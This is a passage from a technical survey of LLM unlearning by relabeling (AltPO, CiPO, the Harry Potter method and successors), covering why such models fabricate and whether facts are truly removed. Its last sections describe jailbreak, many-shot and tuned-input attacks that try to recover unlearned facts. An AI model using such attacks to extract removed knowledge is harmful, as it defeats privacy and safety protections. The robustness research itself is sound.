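Training on alternatives alone barely moved forget quality from its initial 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰, leaving it far below 0.05. One likely reason is that raising the probability of "florist" lowers the probability of other words in general, and the loss doesn't specifically penalize "civil engineer". The answers were still fluent, so forget utility stayed high. Adding gradient ascent fixed the forgetting but made about half of the answers incoherent or inconsistent with the question.

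According to Mekala and colleagues, the cross-entropy version closely matches Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method. The match is only partial, because the Harry Potter method used next-token predictions as training targets, not complete answers to questions.

Forget quality also varied with the number of alternatives. It was 0.06 with one, 0.1 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The researchers wanted several because a model trained on one false answer tends to repeat it with certainty. The model's confidence did fall as the number of alternatives rose. They didn't explain why ten scored worse than five.

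They also had the base Llama-2 7B, which had never seen TOFU, write the alternatives instead, because a model that knows the true answer may include part of it in a supposedly different version, especially if it follows instructions poorly. With these alternatives, forget quality was 0.71 and forget utility was 0.94, so a developer could use a separate model for this step.

### Invented biographies

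Mekala and colleagues acknowledged that AltPO would need changes to work with text other than questions and answers. Jin and colleagues tested a related method, which uses whole passages that the model writes itself, on the famous people in RWKU.

The model was told, "You don't know Stephen King at all", and asked to make up a short biography of him. It was then told that it knew King very well and asked for a real one. DPO used the invented biography as the preferred text and the factual one as the rejected text. Unlike AltPO, this procedure has no retain term.

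On Llama-3 8B, training on invented answers reduced overlap with the true answers on the forget probes from 79.6 to 41.9 out of 100, the same as gradient ascent. NPO reduced it to 26.2. Some answers after training were slightly wrong. The model gave Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930 and credited Alanis Morissette's song "You Oughta Know" to "Alanis Nashe". But it still correctly named *Shark Tank* as Mark Cuban's television show. Training just a small set of added parameters reduced the overlap only to 69.5.

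Jin and colleagues didn't test training on the invented biographies alone. Ye and colleagues did, and they also adapted AltPO to RWKU's real people. They measured how many questions about the forgotten people each model still answered correctly:

| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 80% |
| Invented passages only | 62% | 65% |
| Invented passages with DPO | 37% | 30% |
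| AltPO | 28% | 28% |
| NPO | 35% | 45% |

Training on the passages alone removed the least knowledge from both models, and adding DPO removed much more. These results help interpret Mekala and colleagues' ablation. Low forget quality doesn't by itself show that a model still remembers too much, but in the tests on real people, models trained only on false material clearly still remembered too much. AltPO forgot more than NPO on both models, but for the same amount of forgetting, all three methods based on invented text damaged unrelated knowledge more than the suppression and refusal methods did.

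### Invented reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Changing only the answer leaves the fact the model was meant to forget visible in those steps. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) addresses this by having the model invent the reasoning too.

The model first writes a plausible wrong answer that changes every fact in the original, is no longer than the original and doesn't mention that it is counterfactual. The model then receives a second prompt that presents the wrong answer as the "True Answer", with instructions to believe it is correct, write reasoning that leads to it and "show enough confidence".

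In one example, the question asks for the full name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The original answer is Wei-Jun Chen, and the invented one is Shun-Lin Kao. In the invented reasoning, Kao's name "comes to mind". After a pause to confirm the birth date, the text concludes that Kao "was indeed born" on that day in Taipei. After a second check, it lists two of his supposed books on leadership and concludes that he is the author. Neither check involves looking anything up, and the prompt had already fixed the conclusion.

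Training begins with a few passes of ordinary cross-entropy on the invented reasoning and answers. In each later pass, the current model answers the forget questions again, and its new responses become the rejected examples. The loss is SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the two responses directly, without reference to the original model, and adjusts for their length:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\tilde{y}|}\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log p_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

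Here ỹ is the invented reasoning and answer, $y_{t-1}$ is the model's response after the previous pass, the vertical bars give a response's length and γ is the margin by which the invented response should score higher. Training also keeps the cross-entropy terms on the invented responses and the retain set. Regenerating the rejected examples lets the training target any remaining leaks, and forgetting was substantially worse when Li and colleagues used fixed examples instead. But the procedure rejects the current response whatever it contains, so if the model had started to admit that it didn't know, training would make that admission less likely too.

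Li and colleagues first tested CiPO on a version of TOFU with added reasoning. When the task was to forget 20 authors, its forgetting score rose from 0.14 to 0.55 out of 1 for answers and from 0.05 to 0.45 for reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, fell only from 62% to 59%. A rival method that scrambles the model's internal representations scored higher on forgetting in the reasoning (0.57) but preserved less of the model's general usefulness. NPO and all the refusal methods scored zero on the math problems, so they damaged the model too badly for an informative comparison.

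A second test of CiPO used 260 questions about public figures that the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, already answered correctly. After unlearning half of them, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on that half and rose from 79% to 81% on the other. These scores count any wrong answer as forgetting, including a confident false one, so they don't measure how often CiPO's models fabricate.

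### Editing a false answer into a model

Model editing, a related field, tries to change individual facts in a model, such as outdated ones, without retraining it. Editing methods need a new answer to replace the old one, so using them for unlearning requires choosing that answer. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of replacement on TOFU, again with 20 authors to forget.

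For a question about one of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's popular books, the "dummy" target was the word "dummy". The "incorrect" target named a cookbook, *Culinary Delights: The Spice of Life*. The "avoidant" target, which GPT-4 wrote, stated that no information was available and added that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.

They tried each target with three editing algorithms. ROME locates the part of the model that stores a fact and rewrites the weights there. IKE doesn't change the weights and instead adds the new fact and some examples to the prompt. WISE stores edits in a separate memory. Each cell gives forget quality followed by model utility, and the retrained model scores 1 and 0.61:

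| Algorithm | Dummy | Incorrect | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.12 / 0.15 | model broke down | model broke down |
| IKE | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.47 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ / 0.45 |
| WISE | 4 × 10⁻²¹ / 0.61 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.60 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ / 0.61 |

Only two combinations passed the forget quality test. ROME with the dummy target passed, but its model lost most of its general usefulness and answered questions by repeating "dummy". With the longer targets, ROME's model wrote gibberish or nothing. WISE didn't apply its edits to generated text, so its model kept giving the true answers.

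IKE with false answers was the most successful combination, but Hossain and Kagal noted that it's unsuitable where users can access knowledge left in the model, since the original fact remains in the weights. The benchmark also favored false answers. They took theirs from the wrong answers that come with TOFU, and forget quality is based on the probability of those same wrong answers relative to the correct one, so putting one in the prompt changes the score directly. The avoidant target, the only one that expressed a lack of information, failed with all three algorithms.

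### Tokens, answers, passages and reasoning

These methods all replace the original text with something else, but they differ in how much they replace and in whether they also push the original down:

| Method | Substitute | Text pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter method | One token at each position in the novels | None directly |
| UNDIAL | Adjusted probabilities at each position | The memorized token |
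| AltPO | Five answers per question | The true answer |
| Passage-only training | Invented biographies | None directly |
| RWKU's DPO | Invented biographies | The model's factual biography |
| CiPO | A chain of reasoning and an answer | The model's latest response |
| IKE with incorrect targets | One answer per question, in the prompt | None |

Whole answers are easier to inspect than token-level labels, which contain no false claims to read in advance. A developer could read all 2,000 alternatives for TOFU's 20 authors and remove any that leaked the truth or insulted someone. The developer still wouldn't know what the model would say, as the examples of the actor and the military officer show.

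Passages cover more of a subject than a list of questions does, but keeping them consistent is harder. Ye and colleagues point out that a model writing each passage separately may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. AltPO deliberately uses five alternatives that contradict one another, to keep the model from settling on one. CiPO instead uses a single invented answer per question and aims for confidence in it. Its training data also teaches the model to give false reasons for the false answer. A user who reads the reasoning to judge whether to trust the answer would find a name, a date and a statement that the date had been confirmed.

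## Why the new answers are fluent, confident and false

Evelyn Desmet is one of TOFU's fictional authors, and a model trained on the benchmark learns that she comes from Brussels. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu et al., 2025) compares answers about her birthplace after different unlearning methods. With gradient ascent and a retain term, the model wrote "Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth". With NPO and a retain term, it wrote "everybody". With ULD, it wrote "Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England."

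ULD works much like the reinforced model in the Harry Potter work. It trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's, so other likely words get the highest scores. The fluency, confidence and falsity of the London answer have separate causes, and a developer can remove one and keep the others.

### Fluent targets

Relabeling trains a language model on targets taken from its own writing or predictions. The model was already fairly likely to produce such text, so training has little to change. A token with a probability of 0.3 has a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.001, which might be the first word of an unfamiliar stock refusal, has a loss of about 6.9.

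Suppression gives the model no target text, which lowers the quality of its answers. On WPU's quality rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues measured 0.01 for gradient ascent and 0.16 for NPO, compared with 0.57 for UNDIAL and 0.67 for the reimplemented Harry Potter method.

### Where the true answer's probability goes

Suppressing an answer shifts its probability to other tokens. Suppose that after "Wattenbach was born in" the model gives "Rantzau" a probability of 0.90, "Holstein" 0.06, "Berlin" 0.03 and "Vienna" 0.01. If training lowered only the logit for "Rantzau" until its probability was almost zero, the other three probabilities would grow about tenfold, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and keep their proportions. The model would now answer "Holstein", the region that contains Rantzau. Real training changes parameters that all the tokens share, so the proportions would shift.

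Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from CiPO's, call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They sampled many answers from a model trained on TOFU, sorted them by probability, and had a second language model judge how close each was in meaning to the answer the first model was supposed to forget. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning. During gradient ascent and NPO, these close answers at first became more likely as the exact wording of the original answer became less likely. Gradient ascent eventually made them less likely too, by damaging the model, but under NPO they stayed likely.

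In one example, the model originally answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the answer still contained the fact that she writes in English.

The squeezing effect might also explain why suppression sometimes produces false answers. If the most likely remaining answer is another town rather than a paraphrase of the truth, the model will name that town. AltPO trains the model to give alternative answers, so less probability should move to paraphrases. The claim about AltPO is a prediction, because Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect only for gradient ascent and NPO.

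### False targets

Some substitute answers are invented, such as the florist and the chef that AltPO's model gave as Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents. Others start out as statements about somebody else. Liu and colleagues showed this by using famous replacement names and leaving out the step that changes the name back. They replaced the actress Dany Robin with Donald Trump and trained a model on the resulting predictions. When they asked for Robin's birth name, the model answered that "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

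That answer is true, but it is about the wrong person. Changing the name back makes the answer about the right person again, but also makes it false.

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used 20 names generated by GPT-4, including Paul Marston and Theopompus Philotheou, because lesser-known names led to better forgetting. Llama-2 had probably learned little or nothing about most of these people, so its predictions about them would have been guesses, and the training targets may not have been true of anyone.

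A replacement answer can also be true by chance, especially when a question has few plausible answers. Many authors write in English, so a prediction about a random author could easily give the right language for the author the model was meant to forget.

### Knowledge as a confounder

Liu and colleagues give a causal explanation of why replacing names should work. Their model has three variables: the input text X, the output Y and the knowledge E about the person. In the real world, E includes the fact that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau in 1819. They also imagine parallel universes where E is different, such as one where Wattenbach was born in New York in 1923.

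The knowledge E is a confounder, meaning a common cause that links two things beyond any direct effect of one on the other. Someone who knows Wattenbach's biography writes "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", and the same knowledge leads that person to write "Rantzau" next. Ordinary prediction uses this link:

$$p(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e \mid X=x).$$

Each term is the prediction in one possible universe, weighted by that universe's probability given the text. The name and the date both point to the real Wattenbach, so the true biography gets almost all the weight.

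To remove the link, Liu and colleagues use the *do* operator, a notation for setting a variable by hand instead of observing it:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e).$$

Only the weights on the possible biographies change. The text no longer counts as evidence about which biography is true, so each one keeps its prior weight. Liu and colleagues get their teacher distribution by weighting the biography of every person in the population equally.

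Llama-2 has seen only one universe, so they approximate the others with name replacement:

1. Replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in the text with another name, such as "Paul Marston".
2. Ask the original model to complete a passage about Paul Marston and record its next-token probabilities.
3. Where the text refers to the person, move the probability of "Marston" back to "Wattenbach".
4. Repeat this for 20 names, average the probabilities and train a copy of the model to match the average.

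The instruction in step 2 matters because the rest of the passage still describes Wattenbach and may conflict with what the model knows about the other person. Removing the instruction led to more fabricated answers. Under this account, the Harry Potter method uses only one of the possible universes and skips step 3.

The approach assumes that knowledge about everyone and everything else stays fixed, and that the input influences the output and not the reverse. The sentence "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach" breaks the second assumption, because the writer chose "Germany" to fit the name at the end. Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting such text in the style of Wikipedia, which usually names the person first.

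Nothing in the formula makes the model abstain. Taken literally, the formula gives a distribution of birthplaces across the whole population. Whether the model then names a town depends on how it turns that distribution into an answer.

### What a single answer leaves out

The Harry Potter method keeps only the highest-scoring token at each position as the label. Suppose the scores correspond to probabilities of 0.4 for Berlin, 0.3 for Hamburg and 0.3 for Vienna. The label is then "Berlin", with no record that it was only slightly ahead, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives Berlin a probability of 1. Training normally stops well before that point, but every step moves the probability toward 1.

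Training on the teacher's full distribution preserves any uncertainty in it. But a single teacher may be confident, and then the model will learn to be confident too. Averaging the distributions of several teachers helps when they are confident in different answers.

For example, suppose the text is "The birthplace of Wilhelm Wattenbach is" and there are 20 replacement names. Suppose also that, for each name, the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a different town, 0.06 to "not", which could begin "not known", and 0.14 to other words.

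| Next token | One name | Average of 20 names |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest town | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| "not" | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All towns together | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A model that always chooses the most likely token will name a town if it learned from one teacher and write "not" if it learned from the average of the teachers. Averaging splits probability among different towns, while every teacher gives some probability to the same way of declining. In this example, averaging also raises the entropy by 0.8 × log 20, or about 2.4 nats, as long as every teacher distributes the remaining 0.14 in the same way.

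If the 0.8 is split evenly, "Not" becomes the most likely token only when there are at least 14 names, because 0.8 / 13 is slightly more than 0.06. If two of the 20 teachers agreed on London, London would get 0.08 and be the most likely token instead. Questions with few likely answers, such as a person's native language, should therefore be harder to turn into abstentions than questions about birthplaces. The total probability of naming a town is still 0.8, so a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would still name one 80% of the time.

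### Evidence from replacement names

Liu and colleagues' model with 20 replacement names abstained on over 90% of WPU's questions about forgotten people. When asked about Benedetto Varchi, it responded with an apology for finding no information and a suggestion that the name was misspelled. The version with one replacement name described him as a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher.

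They then varied the number of names while keeping everything else the same. They ran 30 experiments for each number, combining five pairs of people to forget with six sets of replacement names. As the number of names increased, fabrication became less common and the results varied less between runs. The same was true when they used the averaged teacher to answer questions directly, so the tendency to abstain was already present before training. Although the training text was Wikipedia pages, the trained model also abstained when answering questions.

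They attribute this to averaging, which flattens the probabilities until answers like "I don't know" emerge. The ablation supports that explanation. However, another comparison in the same paper suggests that averaging was not the main improvement over the Harry Potter method:

| Method | Answers GPT-4 judged to say the information was unavailable |
|---|---|
| Harry Potter method, reimplemented | 49% |
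| Improved method, one name | 82% |
| Improved method, 20 names | 84% |
| NPO | 32% |
| Gradient ascent | 69% |

Most of the gain came with the instruction to write about the replacement person and the step that changes the name back. Averaging added only two points here, although Liu and colleagues report a larger benefit when the model had to forget just two people.

The gradient ascent figure also shows a weakness in the measure. GPT-4 had to classify each reply as either an answer or a statement that the information was unavailable, with no category for gibberish, so it probably counted much of the gradient ascent model's output as the second. This matters less for the averaged model, whose answers scored 0.86 for quality.

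### Confidence with several invented answers

AltPO spreads the probability differently, by training on several false answers that contradict one another. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, the model would do best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training answers, so five different answers would each get 0.2. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, where two of the five answers were identical, the repeated answer would get 0.4. AltPO's loss also compares each alternative with the original answer, so it doesn't lead to exactly these probabilities, but the alternatives still train the model toward different answers.

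Mekala and colleagues measured what they call self-confidence, the probability that a model gives to its responses to questions in the forget set:

| Model | Self-confidence | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Retrained model | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| AltPO, one alternative | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| AltPO, two alternatives | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| AltPO, five alternatives | 0.78 | 0.74 |
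| AltPO, ten alternatives | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Even with ten alternatives, the model gave its answers a probability of 0.65. This may be partly because much of each answer is predictable whatever the facts are. In "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a renowned chef", the uncertainty is mainly in the last two words.

NPO produces the lowest confidence, but the model is often unsure which nonsense to write, so low confidence alone doesn't make an answer better. Mekala and colleagues wanted low confidence so that a developer could detect and filter out uncertain answers. This would work only if the model were clearly more confident in its true answers than in its false ones.

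The retrained model had never seen the 20 authors, yet it gave its answers about them a surprisingly high probability of 0.89. A model can therefore be confident in a false answer without relabeling. AltPO with one alternative was about as confident as the retrained model but only just passed the forget quality test. With five alternatives, it was less confident and its forget quality was much better. Liu and colleagues' averaged model is also further from the retrained model than their one-name version.

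### Does the name still seem familiar?

Chat models often decline questions about people they don't recognize. Sun and colleagues' definition of unlearning requires the same behavior, so that a model's most probable response to a question about a forgotten fact is a refusal. Relabeled models often don't refuse. One hypothesis is that the model still recognizes the forgotten name, and that this stops it from abstaining. Relabeling does repeat the name many times during training. AltPO trains on 20 questions per author with five alternatives each, for two passes, so the model sees 200 examples about each author it is supposed to forget.

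Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for the first part of the hypothesis in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

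"Do I Know This Entity?" reports that some features inside a language model were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same features worked across all four categories tested: athletes, movies, cities and songs. They separated known and unknown names best in the middle layers of the network.

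Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features' strength while the 2-billion-parameter chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.
- Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced the number of refusals. The model normally declined to say when an invented player called Wilson Brown was born, but with the feature strengthened it made up an answer.
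- Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

These experiments show that recognition features can cause a model to abstain or fabricate. The effects were weaker in larger models, and the researchers strengthened the features far beyond their ordinary levels. The known-name feature had only a weak effect, which suggests that abstention depends more on an active "unknown" signal than on the absence of a "known" one.

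The closest test on unlearned models is by Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They used gradient ascent on famous people from RWKU until Llama-3.1 8B no longer gave correct answers about them, or until training reached its limit. They then measured the recognition features for 20 of the names and found that gradient ascent had weakened the known-name features somewhat but hadn't strengthened the unknown-name features. If Ferrando and colleagues are right about what causes refusals, such a model would lack the signal that leads it to say it doesn't know.

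Yamashita and colleagues also trained models directly to weaken the known-name features and strengthen the unknown-name ones. On Llama-3.1, this reduced correct answers about 100 people from 81.1% to 46.8%, while accuracy on other subjects barely changed (83.9% to 83.5%). But they didn't test relabeling, and they checked only whether a response contained the true answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change made the model abstain.

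Two earlier results limit the hypothesis. The retrained TOFU model gave confident answers about authors whose names it had never seen, so familiarity can't be necessary for fabrication. It was trained on questions about 180 other authors, always with a specific answer, and may have learned to answer every such question that way. Liu and colleagues' averaged model was also trained on passages containing the forgotten person's name, yet it still abstained. Either averaging makes the name seem unfamiliar, or a model can learn to abstain from questions about a name it recognizes.

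### Learning new facts

Research on ordinary fine-tuning offers a different explanation, since training uses the same loss for an invented answer as for a new fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that confident false predictions appear while a model is learning about the people in its training data. This would fit the retrained TOFU model, which learned facts about 180 authors and also became confident about the other 20.

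In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model reached 93% accuracy on familiar facts that were not in its training set, then lost about 15 percentage points as it learned unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy remained stable when the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out, so the errors came from learning new facts and not simply from further training.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) traces such errors to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. After learning new facts, the model attended less to the key name in a question and relied more on the words around it. A relabeled model with the same problem might respond mainly to the words "author", "father" and "profession" and give a typical profession. This is almost the opposite of the familiar-name hypothesis, which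 attributes the false answer to the model recognizing the name.

The study also found that training on a small amount of known material late in the process restored attention to the name and substantially reduced false answers. The retain set in relabeling might have a similar effect. But in the study, the problem was worse when everything the model learned about one type of knowledge was new, and relabeling replaces every answer about the forgotten subject.

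Reduced attention doesn't always lead to fabrication. Tan and colleagues trained a model to pay less attention to the words that carry facts in the forget set. When asked about Evelyn Desmet's birthplace, it answered, "Nobody knows." GPT-4 found no false replacement answers in the main test, and the rate rose only to 5–7% when the researchers reworded the questions or added errors to them. Some of the replies were garbled, though, rather than clear admissions of ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name features reduce the attention that normally retrieves facts about a name. Less attention to a name can therefore accompany either abstention or fabrication, so some other factor must determine which occurs.

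Testing the familiar-name hypothesis would require looking inside relabeled models. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, point out that a model's answers don't show whether its internal representation of a person has weakened. An experiment could compare Liu and colleagues' one-name and 20-name models, which start from the same network and train on the same passages. If the hypothesis is right, the unknown-name features should be more active in the model that abstains, and strengthening them in the other model should make it stop inventing answers.

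## Whether the true answer is removed or covered

A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Wattenbach's birthplace may have lost the true answer, "Rantzau", or may still store it but output the substitute. The reply is the same either way. A developer who wanted the fact removed for privacy or safety needs to know which happened, because other people may be able to extract a stored fact by rewording the question or training the model a little more.

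### Two definitions of removal

Sun and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as a graph in which each fact links a subject (Wattenbach) to an object (Rantzau) through a relation (born in). Removal deletes this link, while obfuscation leaves it in place and adds new ones, such as a link from Wattenbach to Berlin. Sun and colleagues class the Harry Potter method, its successors and NPO as obfuscation.

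Their condition for removal compares two entropies:

$$H_{\text{unlearned}}(Y \mid X, R) \approx H_{\text{never trained on the fact}}(Y \mid X, R).$$

Here X is the subject, R the relation and Y the object. Obfuscation should leave the left side too small, because it only moves probability from the true object to a few false ones.

The old link may survive relabeling because the loss contains no term for "Rantzau", so training can succeed just by strengthening the link to "Berlin". The model might then still give the true answer to a question that rules out Berlin or lists Rantzau among several options.

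The entropy condition also fails some models that have lost the fact, such as one that no longer stores "Rantzau" but has firmly learned "Berlin" and so has low entropy. Sun and colleagues also require that the most probable response be a refusal. This assumes a model that declines when it lacks the answer, but the retrained TOFU model was confident about authors it had never seen.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a definition that ignores how the model answers:

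$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. By this definition, a model could confidently answer "Berlin" and still have lost the fact.

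Relabeling can leak information about the true answer, because the developer picks a substitute that differs from it. If 1948 and 1949 were the only candidates and a model was trained to answer 1949, anyone who knew the procedure could infer that the right year was 1948. A false birthplace reveals very little, since it rules out only one town.

### Early tests of the Harry Potter model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich released. Its familiarity score was 77% below the original Llama-2's and stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's training, raised the score modestly, as did including the opening lines of the first book, or a summary, in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the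 series, brought the score close to the original model's.

That last result is ambiguous because training on 8,000 sentences from the books also teaches the model their content. Lynch and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 the same training, and it still did better than the unlearned model.

Their other tests dropped the familiarity score, which they suspected of favoring a method that trains the model to avoid terms specific to the books. On trivia questions written by GPT-4, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original at short answers and nearly as well at choosing between two options. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate for the unlearned model as for the original.

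These results suggest that most of the knowledge survived and that the model may have fabricated answers less often than the examples from Qu and colleagues' informal tests imply.

### Open, yes/no and multiple-choice questions

Sun and colleagues designed their questions to distinguish obfuscation from removal. They unlearned five pairs of people from the WPU benchmark, one pair at a time, and averaged the results. The main model was Llama-3.1 8B, and the relabeling method was WHP+, the improved Harry Potter method.

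On open questions, WHP+ appears to work:

| Method | Overlap with the true answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0 | 0% |
| NPO | 35.2 | 0% |
| WHP+ | 21.0 | 9.2% |
| DF-MCQ | 10.7 | 92.7% |

Overlap is ROUGE-L recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The remaining 21 points for WHP+ overstate how much of the true answers it reveals, because false and true answers often share words when both repeat part of the question. The model made up most of its replies, including the claim that Wattenbach was Chancellor of Germany. DF-MCQ, Sun and colleagues' own method, evens out the probabilities of multiple-choice options.

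Each yes/no question proposed a possible answer, such as "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" or "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Geneva?" Some of the false answers came from the WHP+ training passages. The WHP+ model said yes to every question, whether the proposed answer was true or false. The original model also tended to say yes, but it correctly rejected 70% of the false answers from the training passages and 52% of the other false answers.

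The model says yes to Geneva as well as to Rantzau, so a yes to Rantzau doesn't show that the true link survives. The model will also confirm false rumors about Wattenbach when a user asks, which is another kind of false answer. When Sun and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of training passages, the settings that hid the true answers best also produced the most yeses, with a correlation of 0.84.

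The multiple-choice questions test more directly whether the true answer survives. Each has five options: the true answer, a false one from the training passages, and three other false ones. Random guessing would score 20%, with an entropy of log 5, or about 1.61.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy | Probability of the planted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
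| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The WHP+ model picks the true answer more often than chance, so some of the old knowledge remains. It also favors the false option it saw in training. An entropy of 1.10 is what a model would have if it split its probability equally among three options.

The 36.7% is an average over very different cases:

| Pair of people | Accuracy before | Accuracy after WHP+ | Probability of the planted option |
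|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 40.6% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 32.5% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 57.4% | 20.6% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 100% | 18.2% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 48.7% | 71.8% | 0.11 |

For pairs 3 and 4 the model did no better than guessing, so this test found no evidence that the true answer remained. For pair 5 it did better than before unlearning, and without that pair the average would be 28%. Some of the remaining gap above 20% may come from clues in the questions, since a German name suggests a German birthplace. Comparison with a retrained model would measure how much, but nobody can readily build one for real people who appear throughout the web. After WHP+, the true answer was still recoverable for at least one pair.

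DF-MCQ's perfect entropy is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because the method trains for a flat distribution over the options. The yes/no questions are a fairer test. When Sun and colleagues required the DF-MCQ model to answer yes or no, it said yes to 78% of the true proposals and to 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones, which is close to indifference.

Sun and colleagues concede that "there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning". They argue that with an unlimited supply of different false answers, dropping the old link between question and answer would be easier for a model than memorizing every new one. This is impractical for open-ended questions, which have too many possible answers, so they trained on a few answer options instead.

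### Abstention rates of 9% and over 90%

Liu and colleagues reported that their model abstained on over 90% of questions from the same benchmark. WHP+ is their name for the version of their method that uses one replacement name, and Sun and colleagues say they followed the published implementation. The two set-ups differ in at least four ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
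| Base model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Teacher distribution | Average over 20 names | One person's for each passage |
| Training passages | The target's own Wikipedia page | Passages the teacher wrote about other people, with the target's name put in |
| Parameters trained | All | A small added set |

The base model probably isn't the main cause. Liu and colleagues found similar trends on Llama-3 8B, and Sun and colleagues measured only 12% abstention when they ran WHP+ on Qwen2.5 7B.

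Averaging explains at most part of the gap. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the one-name version still abstained on 82% of questions. But they found that averaging helped more when the model had to forget only two people, which is the setting Sun and colleagues used.

The training passages look like the more important difference. Liu and colleagues' teacher is given Wattenbach's life story with his name changed to Paul Marston. After "was born in 1819 in the town of", it must predict the birthplace of someone it has little information about, in a text it didn't generate, so its probabilities are probably spread out. Sun and colleagues' teacher generates its own passage, so most of the words are ones to which it already gave high probability. With the name changed, the result is a coherent biography of a false Wattenbach, which makes their version of WHP+ closer to training on invented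 biographies.

The number of trained parameters may matter too, since Sun and colleagues had to increase it on Qwen2.5 before DF-MCQ made the model abstain. Liu and colleagues varied the number of names on its own. They also trained a version on biographies of the targets invented by GPT-4, and it hid the true facts about as well. But neither team trained on the other's kind of passage, so the explanation by passages remains a conjecture. Training Sun and colleagues' student on the Wikipedia pages, with everything else unchanged, could test it. The 9% figure applies to one recipe and can't be generalized to all relabeling.

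### Attempts to bring the true answer back

Liu and colleagues attacked their models in two ways. One attack put up to 100 ordinary questions and answers before the real question, to get the model into the habit of answering. The other, which needs access to the model's internals, added numerical inputs tuned to make the reply begin with something like "Here's the answer". They scored how well each model kept the facts back, with 100 as the best result:

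| Method | No attack | Many examples | Tuned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act as if ignorant | 82.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |
| Harry Potter method, reimplemented | 75.9 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Improved method, one name | 87.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| Improved method, 20 names | 86.4 | 86.7 | 75.8 |

A bare instruction hides almost nothing from these attacks, while name replacement resists them fairly well. But both attacks only prompt the model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might succeed where these failed.

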